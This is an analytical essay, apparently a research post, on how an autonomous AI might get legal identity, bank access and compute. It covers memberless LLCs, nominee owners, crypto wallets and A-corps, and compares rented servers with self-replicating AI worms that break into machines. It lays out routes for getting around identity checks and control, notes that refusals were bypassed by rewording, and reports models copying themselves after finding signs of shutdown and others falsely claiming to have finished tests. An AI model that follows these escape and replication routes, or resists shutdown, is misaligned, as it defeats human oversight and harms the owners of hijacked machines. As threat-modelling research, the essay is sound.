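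In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it appears, because the leading closed models keep improving and also become cheaper to run at any given level of performance. A copy that can use only open-weight models has fewer options than a lawful business, which can choose whichever open or closed model is cheapest for the job.

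The gap could also widen again. In late November, EconoTimes reported that US limits on access to advanced processors might delay the next models from two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.AI. Open-weight models have kept up partly by getting bigger, which makes them more expensive to run. Kimi K2.7 fits on a server that costs about $17,000 a month, while K3 needs one for about $62,500. A copy can avoid that expense by buying access to K3 from a provider, but only if the provider accepts it as a customer.

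## Can software hold a company, a bank account and a server contract?

A provider that accepts a customer makes a contract, and a contract needs a legal person on each side. A legal person is anyone or anything that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Human beings and companies qualify, but software does not. Michalski (2018) explains in *How to Sue a Robot* that the law treats robots as property, so anyone harmed by a robot has to find someone else to sue.

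Software isn't an agent in the legal sense either. Agency law governs cases in which one party acts on behalf of another, and Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* notes that both must be persons. The Restatement, a standard summary of US agency law, calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". So if a company's AI orders a server, the company is the customer, just as if an employee had placed the order. If no person or company is using the AI, it is unclear who the customer is.

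An AI's order for a server might still go through, and the AI can hold the password and use the server for months without anyone asking about its legal status. But if the provider closed the account and kept an advance payment, the AI could not sue for the money.

Courts might also not enforce some contracts that software makes for somebody else. Most US states have adopted a uniform law on electronic transactions, which lawyers drafted in the 1990s with basic automation in mind. Scholz (2018) warns that courts could read it as validating any contract made with an algorithm just because the contract is electronic, which would create opportunities for fraud and market manipulation. Scholz finds the case for enforcing such contracts under ordinary contract law weak. Using a company does not remove this doubt, but it gives the other side a party to hold to the deal.

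### Bayern's company without members

The owners of a limited liability company (LLC) are called members. They run it under an operating agreement, a private contract that can set almost any rules they like. Bayern, who imagined the vending-machine business that LoPucki discussed, argued that these rules could put software in control and that the members could then leave. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, introduced the idea, and Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, set it out in four steps:

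1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software's equipment and any relevant intellectual property to the company.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves a memberless company.

The software is still property after this process, but the company that owns it must act on the software's decisions. Bayern points out that businesses already let software determine legal rights. An operating agreement may set payments to the owners using a formula that a computer calculates and none of them fully understands, and courts will enforce the result because the owners agreed to it.

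The company Bayern describes could own property, make contracts and go to court, but the government could still regulate, sue or dissolve it. Bayern does not claim that software would gain constitutional rights. The company would need a way to respond to lawsuits, because a court can rule against a defendant that fails to appear. Bayern suggests that the founder could hire a lawyer in advance, with authority only to defend the company.

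### The 90-day rule

One objection is that many states dissolve an LLC that has no members. More than twenty base their law on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. The 90-day period allows for ordinary gaps in ownership. In one of Bayern's examples, a family's LLC has no members for up to 30 days after the second parent dies, while the children decide whether to join.

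Bayern replies that the 90-day limit is only a default, which an operating agreement can change or remove. The model act lists the provisions that an agreement cannot override. The list includes dissolution by a court in certain cases, but not the 90-day limit. An official comment on the newer version also describes the dissolution rules as defaults, except for those on dissolution by a court or a state agency.

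The wording of some state laws also supports Bayern's argument. New York allows an LLC to go without members for 180 days "or such other period" as its operating agreement provides. Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for replacing the last member who leaves. FindLaw's *Nevada Revised Statutes § 86.490* covers the dissolution of an LLC that has not yet issued any ownership interest or started business.

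These laws show that legislators knew a company might lack members, but they are weaker evidence that legislators meant to let a company trade indefinitely without them. Nevada's provision applies only before the company begins business, and the model act's drafters were thinking of "shelf" companies, which someone forms in advance and keeps until a buyer needs one.

Bayern adds that dissolution would not end the company at once, because it would first have to wind up its affairs. That can take years, and software could be in control during that time. But a company that is winding up is supposed to finish its business and pay its debts, so an AI that took on new customers would give a court a good reason to intervene.

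### Scherer's objection and two alternatives

The lawyer Matthew Scherer thinks courts would reject the device, partly because of how statutes define an LLC (*Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, 2018). New York's statute defines it as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so he argues that a company with no members is no longer an LLC. He also notes that the statutes repeatedly assume members or managers will be in charge, and that New York's refers to a manager as "him or her".

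Bayern has good answers to the arguments based on the statutes' wording. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and another part of the same law plainly allows a period without members. The phrase "him or her" cannot exclude companies, because New York has long allowed one company to manage another. In the model act, a "member-managed" company is any company that is not "manager-managed", so the term doesn't prove that a member must exist.

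Scherer's broader point, which is harder to answer, is that courts sometimes refuse to apply a statute literally when the result would be absurd, and a judge might think it absurd for a business to have no human behind it. Bayern replies that one-person companies once seemed improper too, and that a court would need a reason to object other than the arrangement's strangeness.

Two alternatives avoid the question of whether an LLC can have no members. In the first, a founder creates two LLCs, makes each the sole member of the other and then leaves both. Each company has a member, as the law requires, but no human owns either. LoPucki found Bayern's reading of the New York and model statutes questionable but accepted that the two-company arrangement would probably work in nearly every state.

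The second keeps human members but makes it almost impossible for them to act. Bayern imagines 1,000 people, mostly strangers, who each accept a small payment to join an LLC. Any change to its rules needs the agreement of 990 of them, and 20 have already promised to vote no. A small group of friends could do something similar by requiring unanimous consent to interfere with the software. Members might still ask a court to dissolve the company over the deadlock, but courts rarely agree.

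Only one state would have to accept one of these designs, because under the internal affairs doctrine, US courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal governance, such as who may vote and who may manage. The doctrine doesn't require a bank in another state to open an account for the company.

### How a challenge might reach a court

Bayern doubts that anyone could challenge such a company. Suppose it buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the owner. They may dislike this, but they have suffered no legal wrong. Cancelling the sale would also be unfair if the seller got the house back and kept the money.

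A customer who owes the company money is more likely to challenge its status. If the company sued for an unpaid bill, the customer could argue that the company had dissolved long ago and could no longer trade. The customer would benefit from winning, and the judge could rule on that one debt without undoing years of other transactions. The founder's heirs or creditors might also claim the company's assets, a risk LoPucki raised when discussing corporations that issue no shares.

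State policy is mixed. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an essay published by the California Law Review, discusses laws in Idaho and Utah that deny legal personhood to AI. Such laws would not clearly stop Bayern's method, because the legal person would be the company and not the software, but a judge could cite them as evidence that the state opposed the result. However, several states have changed their business law to accommodate businesses that run on code (Reyes 2021). Vermont, for example, lets certain LLCs use blockchain technology to govern themselves "in whole or in part".

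Ordinary corporations look less suitable. According to *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, a Northwestern University Law Review article, US law requires a corporation's managers to be human but lets legal persons manage other kinds of firm. It recommends keeping that distinction because corporations tend to have larger effects on the public. LoPucki tested the rule by applying to form a Delaware corporation that had no board of directors and took its orders from an LLC. Delaware approved the application, but a court might not uphold the arrangement if someone challenged it.

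### Why LoPucki thought these companies dangerous

Bayern saw few disadvantages in letting software run companies with no members, since it could already do much the same with one willing human collaborator. LoPucki replied that needing a human collaborator is a safeguard. Almost anyone would refuse to take part in some kinds of harm, and friends and family might pressure a person who didn't refuse. Software might have no such limits, and even the threat of losing its company's money might not deter it if the money were only a means to some goal.

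LoPucki also thought people would have reasons to create such companies and give up control. Some would want to finance terrorism, promote a cause or control their descendants' behaviour after their own deaths. Others might simply be curious, as some people who wrote computer viruses have been. A founder might also hope to avoid punishment. If the founder told the software only to maximise its returns and it later committed a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the founder intended it. They could perhaps still prosecute the founder for releasing the software recklessly.

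The company would only partly protect its founder. Bayern notes that an LLC shields its members from the company's liabilities but not from liability for their own wrongdoing. A victim could sue the designer for negligently releasing a dangerous system, provided someone could identify the designer and the designer had money.

LoPucki's argument is strongest for a company that has no people behind it. If the company needs a person to open its bank account, the police have somebody to question. LoPucki cites investigators who found that front men, as distinct from professional company agents, usually confess when the police confront them. However, a person who took instructions from software by email might know little about where the software ran or how many other companies it used.

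### What a shell company adds

A shell company provides the stable identity that LoPucki described and also separates whoever makes the decisions from the business that carries them out. In 2018, Delaware required a corporation to name a person who formed it, a local agent and a human contact, but none of them had to know who really owned it.

A shell company cannot give a bank a date of birth, a face or a passport. If it names a second company as its controller, the bank will ask who controls that one. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, defines a beneficial owner as the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company. According to a World Bank handbook that LoPucki quotes, a company therefore "can never be the ultimate controller". Software doesn't meet the definition either, so the pair of LLCs that own each other has no beneficial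 owner to report.

LoPucki concluded that a duty to disclose beneficial owners would force such a company either to admit that software controlled it or to lie. But if one cooperative person really owned the company and left the decisions to the software, the company could truthfully name that person as its owner. It would have to lie only if someone asked who was actually in control.

### The law on beneficial owners

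When LoPucki wrote in 2018, a bill to make US companies disclose their beneficial owners had been before Congress for nine years and seemed unlikely to pass. Congress enacted such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in January 2021. From January 2024 it required most small companies to report anyone who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control over them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

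Lawsuits repeatedly interrupted enforcement of the Corporate Transparency Act, and in March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners. Companies formed abroad still had to report if they registered to do business in a US state, but they did not have to name owners who were US persons. A federal appeals court ruled in December 2025 that the Act was constitutional, but domestic companies remained exempt because the exemption came from FinCEN's own interim rule. FinCEN could reverse it without a new law. While the exemption lasts, a company formed in the US and run by software does not have to report its owners to the federal government under the Act.

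Britain, by contrast, has tightened its rules. Since 2016, British companies have had to identify people with significant control, which usually means those with more than 25% of the shares or votes. Every company also needs at least one human director. In November 2025, the UK made identity checks compulsory for new directors and began phasing them in for existing ones. An AI could not lawfully form a British company without a person willing to go through the check.

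EU countries must keep central registers of beneficial owners. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down a rule that opened these registers to the general public, but authorities can still use them, and so can banks when they check customers. If a company has no identifiable beneficial owner, EU law requires it to name its senior managers instead, so a company with no owners would still need a human manager. A stricter EU regulation, which will apply directly in every member state, takes effect in July 2027.

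### Where a person is still necessary

The US exemption removed a report to the government but not the checks that banks make. Since 2018, US banks have had to ask most companies that open an account to name anyone who owns at least 25% of the company and one person with significant responsibility for running it. A memberless company could truthfully say it had no such owner, but it would have nobody to name as the person in charge. An agent can type an invented birth date into a web form, as one did in Andon Labs' trial, but a bank also has to verify the person's identity.

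Tax creates a similar problem. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives companies a tax number, which banks usually ask for, and the application must name a human who controls the company. The IRS's default rules also don't cover an LLC with no members (owners). They treat an LLC with one owner as part of that owner and an LLC with several owners as a partnership. An LLC with no members might be able to elect to pay tax as a corporation, but somebody would still have to sign its tax return.

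| Step | Whom the company must name | Could a company with no human being behind it do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Register an LLC in the US | Usually a person or firm that files the form, and a local agent | Probably |
| Register a company in the UK | At least one human director who has passed an identity check | No |
| Get a US tax number | A human being who controls the company | No |
| Open a US bank account | A human being who runs the company, and any owner with at least 25% | No |
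| Accept card payments | Usually a human representative, as well as a bank account for the money | Not with an ordinary processor |
| Rent a server | Depends on the provider; sometimes only a means of payment | Sometimes |
| Hold cryptocurrency | Nobody | Yes, though its legal ownership might be unclear |

The server contract may be the easiest of these to obtain. Know-your-customer laws developed mainly for banks and other financial firms, and cloud companies have largely set their own rules. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. Without such a requirement, the main identity check on a person renting a server may be the one their bank did before issuing their card.

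Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes a small experiment in which an AI runs a business with $100, 60 days and a target of $10,000 in revenue. A human owns the company, set up its accounts and gave the AI a prepaid card, because there are "bank-side things an AI legally can't do". The AI then chose the product, the price and the marketing. By the end of the second day it had made no sales.

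The site also has a stop file, which works only if the AI obeys it. The prepaid card is a firmer limit, because whoever controls the company's bank account can cut off the AI's money, even if they take no part in running the business.

### A human nominee or a cryptocurrency wallet

A nominee is a person who lends a company their name as its owner or director and follows someone else's instructions. Nominee directors are common in lawful business. LoPucki found that the busiest had each held more than 4,000 directorships, which left little time to supervise any of the companies. The law requires every director to act in the company's interest, whoever chose them, but many follow the owner's instructions because the owner can replace them.

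A nominee would get an AI past the identity check, but a nominee who is the sole member of an LLC can normally rewrite the operating agreement and take the money. Bayern calls this arrangement "fragile" for that reason. The AI could not easily sue, because the nominee would control the LLC, the only legal person able to bring the case. A nominee might also die, lose interest or become frightened when a bank asked questions. Splitting ownership among several people would make theft harder, but each new owner could talk to the police.

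A cryptocurrency wallet requires no such trust, because whoever has the key controls the money. Bayern argued in 2014 that a program could run a business without banks if its customers and suppliers were willing to use bitcoin. The example was a program that stored customers' backup files and paid for its own disk space.

Controlling a wallet doesn't make software its legal owner, though. If someone copied the key and emptied the wallet, software with no company would have no standing to reclaim the money. Bayern thought courts could help victims of the software by letting them sue it directly and by seizing its keys, but current law, as Michalski describes it, doesn't allow anyone to sue a robot.

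An AI with a cryptocurrency wallet also faces identity checks whenever it needs ordinary money. US and EU rules require exchanges that trade cryptocurrency for dollars or euros to identify their customers, and from 2027 an EU regulation will ban crypto companies from keeping anonymous accounts. A wallet works best for an AI that can both earn and spend in cryptocurrency. An AI whose customers want to pay by card needs a person, or an intermediary that has already passed the checks.

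A nominee gives the AI access to most ordinary customers and suppliers, but that one person can end the business. If the AI uses a wallet instead, nobody can cut it off from its money, but it can't trade with many customers and suppliers. An AI could combine the two methods by keeping its savings in a wallet and using a nominee's company for daily trade. If the nominee betrayed it, the AI would lose only the money in the company's account, though it would need to find another nominee.

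### A registered company for AI agents

Some scholars would rather create a legal form for AI agents than leave them to use existing ones. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AIs would run and identifiable people would own. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts and go to court.

The proposal addresses two problems, which the article calls "thin" and "thick" identity. Thin identity means knowing which human was responsible for an AI, which a court needs to establish when the AI causes harm. Thick identity means being able to tell one AI from another, even though AIs can copy themselves, split up and work in groups. Courts need this because the law may also have to influence an AI directly, since its owner can't watch everything it does.

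Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate. The human owner would give it to an AI manager, which could pass limited powers to other AIs, such as permission to spend up to a certain amount. An action without the certificate would have no legal effect on the A-corp. A seller could therefore check that an order was valid without working out which of a thousand copies of an AI had placed it.

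Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs that run an A-corp to guard its money and compute, because they need both to reach their goals. The AIs would share control only with AIs whose goals matched their own, and A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources and close. Over time, each surviving A-corp should behave like a single actor that avoids breaking the law because damages would cost it money. This assumes that the A-corp has enough to lose and that an AI can't easily abandon it and start another. A system that makes copies of itself would be best at switching A-corps in this way.

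An A-corp must have a human owner, so it would not give a self-sustaining AI a lawful identity of its own. Pearson and Cowen point out that an AI nobody can trace to a person has no such owner. The proposal would make it harder for such an AI to operate if cloud companies and banks had to refuse any agent without a certificate and the registry checked each owner's identity. The article argues that voluntary adoption would not be enough.

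A weaker version could make things easier for the AI. A bank today might become suspicious if it found that software made every decision at a small company, but with A-corps that would be normal. An AI with a nominee owner could obtain a genuine certificate and look like thousands of legitimate businesses. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but a nominee might argue that they had no real control and so could not have prevented any. The law could close this gap by making owners responsible for giving up control, or by requiring them to carry insurance.

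The A-corp's effect depends less on its certificate than on its human owners. If owners must prove who they are, keep the power to stop the AI and risk losing something themselves, the A-corp would make it easier to hold someone legally responsible for what the AI does. It would make this harder if an owner need only be a name on a form, because AIs would then have a respectable version of the shell company.

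President Javier Milei of Argentina went further in 2026 and proposed letting AI agents own and manage their own corporations. That would remove the need for a nominee owner under Argentine company law. Foreign banks would still have to identify a human being behind the company, unless their own countries changed the rules.

### What a test case would have to show

Bayern's articles cite no case in which a court has upheld a company that software controls and no human being owns. Someone might be able to create such a company in Wyoming, which lets an LLC register as a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group whose members coordinate through a blockchain. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that the school's clinic has considered whether an AI could be the managing member of such an LLC or hold a membership interest in it. Either role would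 raise the question of legal personhood again, because LLC statutes generally define a member as a person.

A useful test of Bayern's argument would need a company whose last human member left more than 90 days before the dispute. The company would then have dissolved unless its operating agreement had validly removed the 90-day limit. The founder must also have kept no power to return, change the agreement or collect the profits. Otherwise a court could treat the founder as the real owner and avoid ruling on Bayern's argument.

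The other side, such as a customer who refused to pay, would then have to argue that the company could no longer trade. If nobody raised the point, a judgment in the company's favour would not establish that it could. The court would also need to decide whether a contract negotiated by the software bound both sides, since the company could exist and still lose on that ground. A court in a second state would have to accept the result before the company could rely on it across the country.

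Even a complete victory would not get the company a bank account. To show that software could run an ordinary business through such a company, the test would also need a bank, a card processor and a tax office to deal with the company while knowing that no human controlled it. If the company satisfied them by naming a nominee, the test would show only that the nominee had a company.

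## Copying to rented machines and to stolen ones

A worm doesn't pay for the computers it runs on, so it doesn't need a nominee or a bank account. It can skip the two hardest parts of running a company, making a profit and passing identity checks, but it has to break into machines that can run its model and keep control of them. In 2026 two research groups built AI systems that spread this way in controlled tests. Tests of copying to rented machines have been more piecemeal. They check whether an agent can open an account, choose a server or start a copy, but not whether it can do all of this with money it has earned.

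### The first tests

METR's *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* divided autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) into four abilities: making money, using it to get more computing power, installing and improving itself on new machines, and noticing when a plan is failing and trying another. METR built three agents on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, then gave each 12 tasks it considered easier than surviving in the real world. Several were steps towards copying, such as setting up an open-source model on an Amazon server, writing a new agent, and making an agent restart whenever its machine did.

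METR's agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one of the hardest, an agent had to trick a student who had agreed to take part into revealing a password. The agent took more than a hundred actions, but it researched a different person with the same name. The agents often failed to create accounts with online services. METR gave them an Amazon account for the server tasks, so success on those tasks would not have shown that they could get one themselves. METR concluded that the agents were far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), but it could not rule out that the next generation would be.

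Two years later, researchers at Fudan University reported much more success in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They connected 32 models to the same agent software and asked each one ten times to create a working copy of itself on another machine. The copy had to keep running without the original. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

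The researchers told the models to copy themselves and gave them much of what they needed. Each system already had access to the target machine, which had basic software installed. The "machines" were separate compartments on one physical server. No system had to pay for anything or get past a security team. The test was therefore closer to a system administrator's job of moving large files and getting software to run in a new place.

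Pan and colleagues also tried a scenario in which a system doing unrelated work came across signs that people intended to shut it down. Some systems then copied themselves without being explicitly told to. That partly answers the objection about instructions, but the systems still had a machine ready for the copy.

### RepliBench

In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published a broader set of tests. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* contains 20 families of tasks, which cover four abilities:

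| Ability | Example task | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Struggled against the more realistic defences |
| Obtain money and compute | Open a cloud account; pass a simple identity check | Good at using cloud companies' websites and handling cryptocurrency, but failed the identity check completely |
| Copy onto new machines | Start a copy that can then make further copies | Struggled |
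| Persist | Set up software that coordinates a network of machines | Struggled, especially to build an agent that would keep running |

The institute simulated outside services such as payment processors where it could. The models sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but this is much less than finding paying customers. The identity check required a fabricated document and a matching photograph. The institute thought that agents without human helpers would have serious trouble using the ordinary financial system, but it expected scores on the identity check to rise as image generation improved.

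The best of the seven models had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine families when given the hardest versions of the tasks. If the attempts are independent, a 50% chance over ten attempts means about a 7% chance on each. That might be enough for starting a server, because an agent can delete a failed one and try again. It is much less useful for opening a bank account, because a bank that rejects a false document may keep a record of it and refuse later applications.

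The scores may understate what the models could do, because some models claimed to have finished a task without taking any action and others refused once they noticed they were in a simulation. A model that fails an essential step probably can't replicate on its own. But because the institute tested each step separately, a model that passes them all might still fail to put them together. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* also says that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate.

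The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the RepliBench evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were still best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as getting money and compute, and weaker at installing copies and keeping access to the new machines. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of any model trying to replicate spontaneously.

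Anthropic published newer results in October 2026. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole replication process in simplified tests that left out some security steps, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Reuters reported that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled, but Anthropic thought small models might be only months away from replicating on household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considered the threat less novel than it seemed.

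If Anthropic is right about household devices, a worm would gain far more than a company. There are huge numbers of these devices, and many owners never update them. A company can already rent a cheap server for a small model, and a small model would probably be bad at running a business.

### Copying by breaking in

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a May 2026 study by the non-profit Palisade Research, tested together two abilities that earlier work had mostly tested separately. An agent had to break into a server and then install a working copy of a model there, along with its agent software and instructions. Palisade counted an attempt as successful if the new copy answered requests.

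| Model that did the work | Successes, leaving out refusals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 | 19% |

The Claude and GPT models installed an open-weight Qwen model instead of copying themselves, because Palisade had no access to their weights. Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The larger one refused to take part in 77 of 124 attempts, so it succeeded in only 7% of the 124. These refusals are weak protection, since Palisade found that rewording the request could overcome them, and people can remove safety training from an open-weight model.

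In a separate demonstration, Palisade gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next one spread to India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. At the 33% success rate from the main tests, three copies in a row would succeed about once in 28 attempts if each copy had a single try. But a real worm could try again and would not need every branch to survive.

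Palisade made the break-ins easy. Each target had one deliberate weakness and no defences, and the agent knew which machine to attack. Palisade's researchers thought the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers a model could break into that also had suitable processors, but they did not test this.

Outside experts were also cautious. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* pointed out that the models had not decided to reproduce. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called the result "a worm with a planner attached". Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, thought the largest models needed too much hardware to spread this way and was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up ordinary attacks.

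### A worm that runs its own model

In June 2026, researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow reported building a prototype worm that spread through an isolated network of 33 virtual machines (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). The network resembled a company's mix of servers, workstations and small devices. The worm ran on an unnamed open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

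The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each. On average, it gained full control of 23 of the 33 machines and installed itself on 20. Some runs reached a seventh generation of copies. Attempts to take control of a machine succeeded only 44% of the time, but after one copy failed, others could try the same machine again.

Older worms carried a fixed set of methods, but the prototype worked out a different approach for each machine. It could also use security notices published after its model was trained. It gained control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with flaws that recent.

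Most of the 20 copies could not have run the model on their own machines. In the simulation, only five of the 33 machines had a processor capable of running it. The other copies had to send requests to machines that could, so they were not independent.

The researchers had too few processors to put real ones on the simulated network and still run many tests at once, so in the main trials a shared pool of their own processors ran the model for every copy. A separate test, using real processors, checked whether the worm could install and start the model on a machine it had taken over. The worm succeeded in about 69% of 32 attempts. Clark estimated in *Import AI 467* that a complete attack, from finding a weakness to starting a copy, would work about 37% of the time. That estimate uses the 88% success rate at installing copies in the main trials. Replacing 88% with 69% lowers the chance of a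 complete attack that also sets up the model to about 29%.

The conditions also favoured the worm because every machine had at least one weakness and could reach all the others, and nobody was trying to stop the attack. On a real network, the vulnerable machines would be scattered among well-protected ones. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in *A new AI-powered computer worm* (Goldman, 2026), said that companies' monitoring and other defences could dramatically change the outcome. But the researchers also limited the worm by leaving out any features for hiding and using a fairly weak model.

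### Rented and stolen machines compared

| | Rented | Stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a new copy | Set-up money, then a monthly bill | No bill, but time and computing power lost on failed attacks |
| Suitable processors | Any that a company will rent out or sell access to | Only those on machines the worm can reach and break into |
| Legal exposure | Can be lawful | Criminal from the first machine |
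| Visibility | Payment records, account details, company registrations | Unusual network traffic, large file transfers, busy processors |
| What ends a copy | An unpaid bill or a closed account | The owner repairs, wipes or switches off the machine |

An AI that steals a machine saves roughly the cost of renting one. For the small models that have spread in tests, the saving is small, since Palisade put the price of a suitable processor at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $700 to $1,400 for 30 days. It could become much larger. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument Clark summarises, expects compute to become more expensive as models become more useful. He thinks an H100 that could do the work of a human software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the rental price at the time. Higher rents would make theft more tempting, but they would also give owners more reason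 to check who is using their processors.

Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre processors in four years, most with enough memory for their worm's model. A worm could reach only a small part of these. Many belong to large cloud companies with good security, and Palisade noted that few servers open to the internet have suitable processors. Owners also tend to keep such expensive equipment busy, so a worm would slow down the owners' work. A paying customer can get processors more easily, except during shortages.

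A rented copy can also use a much better model, such as Kimi K3, by paying a provider for each request. A worm limited to single processors has to use a far smaller model. Using a smaller model hurts spreading less than it hurts earning money, because the worm can keep attacking different machines until an attack works, while a business that makes many mistakes loses its customers.

An AI can't go to prison, whether it rents machines or steals them, so the law matters mainly for the people involved. Releasing a worm is a crime in most countries, but releasing an agent to sell translations might not be, and the company that rents the agent a server commits no crime. The legal difference shrinks if the agent uses a false identity to open its accounts. The threat of punishment has never deterred everyone. According to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti,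 2026), individual hackers regularly released worms from 1998 to 2005 that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Halstead and Righetti think this stopped more because security improved than because there was a lack of willing attackers.

A worm has to get its model onto each new machine that will run it. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests takes up about 119 gigabytes, and O'Reilly told Goldman that security teams could notice such large files crossing a network. O'Reilly expects this to get harder as models get smaller. Palisade's researchers add that companies working on AI move files of this size all the time, and in some of their tests the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face, as an ordinary user would. A copy on a rented machine can do the same without arousing suspicion, but renting leaves paperwork that can lead investigators from one copy to others.

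A cloud company can close a rented copy's account in minutes, along with every account that looks similar. A worm's copies run on machines with many owners, each of whom would have to act. If only some owners clean their machines, the remaining copies can break into those machines again. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI could still identify the model and control its access (Fortune, 2026). It could not have done this with copies running on other people's machines.

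Still, worms can fail suddenly. WannaCry stopped spreading after about seven hours because of a kill switch its makers had accidentally included in its code. A worm whose copies all run on the same software could have a similar fault.

### Does free compute beat a paying company?

Guan and colleagues argue that once someone has released a worm, each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the victims supply the compute. This challenges the argument that renting machines through a company is worth the money because owners of hacked machines remove intruders and repair the flaws that let them in.

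The prototype weakens the point about repairs, because fixing one flaw would not stop a worm that can look for others. It also weakens the point about hardware, because the model needed only one processor. But the trials had no owners who could notice the worm and remove it, so the main advantage of renting machines, avoiding such removal, remains untested.

"Zero marginal cost" also leaves out time. The prototype needed hundreds of requests to its model for each target and took about five days to spread to half of a small, defenceless network. Halstead and Righetti say the main obstacle to a worm on the scale of WannaCry is finding an exceptionally powerful flaw in widely used software. The prototype avoided this obstacle by using many ordinary weaknesses, but as a result it spread far more slowly than WannaCry, which reached hundreds of thousands of machines within days.

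Even so, the prototype grew fast compared with what a business could achieve. It spread from one machine to half of 33 in five days, doubling about every 30 hours on average. The profitable population in the earlier example took about seven months to double. A worm could lose nearly all of its speed on a real network and still grow faster than that population, provided it took over new machines faster than owners cleaned the old ones.

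The larger advantage of theft is that a worm has no bills, so it doesn't need customers. It can survive without income, and any ransom payment would be pure profit. By contrast, all 15 businesses in Andon Labs' trial lost money, even before the cost of running the models. As of December 2026, the evidence favours theft as a way to start spreading. AI systems have carried out every step of it in laboratories, though not under realistic conditions, while agents that try to support themselves by running businesses have not yet got past the first step.

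If AI agents learn to run profitable businesses, renting machines through companies could become a safer way to survive than stealing them, because each machine a worm takes over gives another owner a chance to discover it. Theft might still be the faster way to spread. In Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns*, David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the research, said the same technology could help defenders find and fix the weaknesses that such a worm exploits.

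### Mixed strategies

An AI could use both rented and stolen machines. Guan and colleagues did not let their worm use any cloud accounts or paid model services it might find on a hijacked machine, but they expect a future worm could. The victim would then pay for rented compute, and the worm could use a much stronger model than the hijacked machine could run. But the worm would also depend on a provider that could cut it off, and the victim's bill might reveal the theft.

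An AI might also run on stolen machines until its business earned enough to rent machines. But free compute would not have saved the businesses in Andon Labs' trial, so the AI would need a better business than those. If it stole only single processors, it would also have to run the business on a weaker model than K3.

Conversely, a worm might use a company to spend its criminal income in the ordinary economy. Either combination exposes the lawful part of the system to an investigation of the unlawful part. A hosting company that would never question a customer who pays on time has good reason to do so when police ask why a hijacked machine was exchanging messages with that customer's server. An AI could reduce the risk by keeping the two parts separate, but then they could not easily share money or compute.

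### A common measure

Researchers could compare the two methods by counting how many new copies the average copy starts before it shuts down. For a copy on a rented machine, this number is its lifetime profit divided by the cost of setting up a new copy. The number was 1.5 in the earlier example of a profitable population.

A copy on a stolen machine starts an average of *a* × *L* new copies, where *a* is the number of suitable machines it takes over each month and *L* is the number of months it lasts. Palisade's researchers cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If the average copy lasted that long, it would have to take over at least three suitable machines a month to replace itself. Whether the machines are rented or stolen, the population grows only if the average copy starts more than one other.

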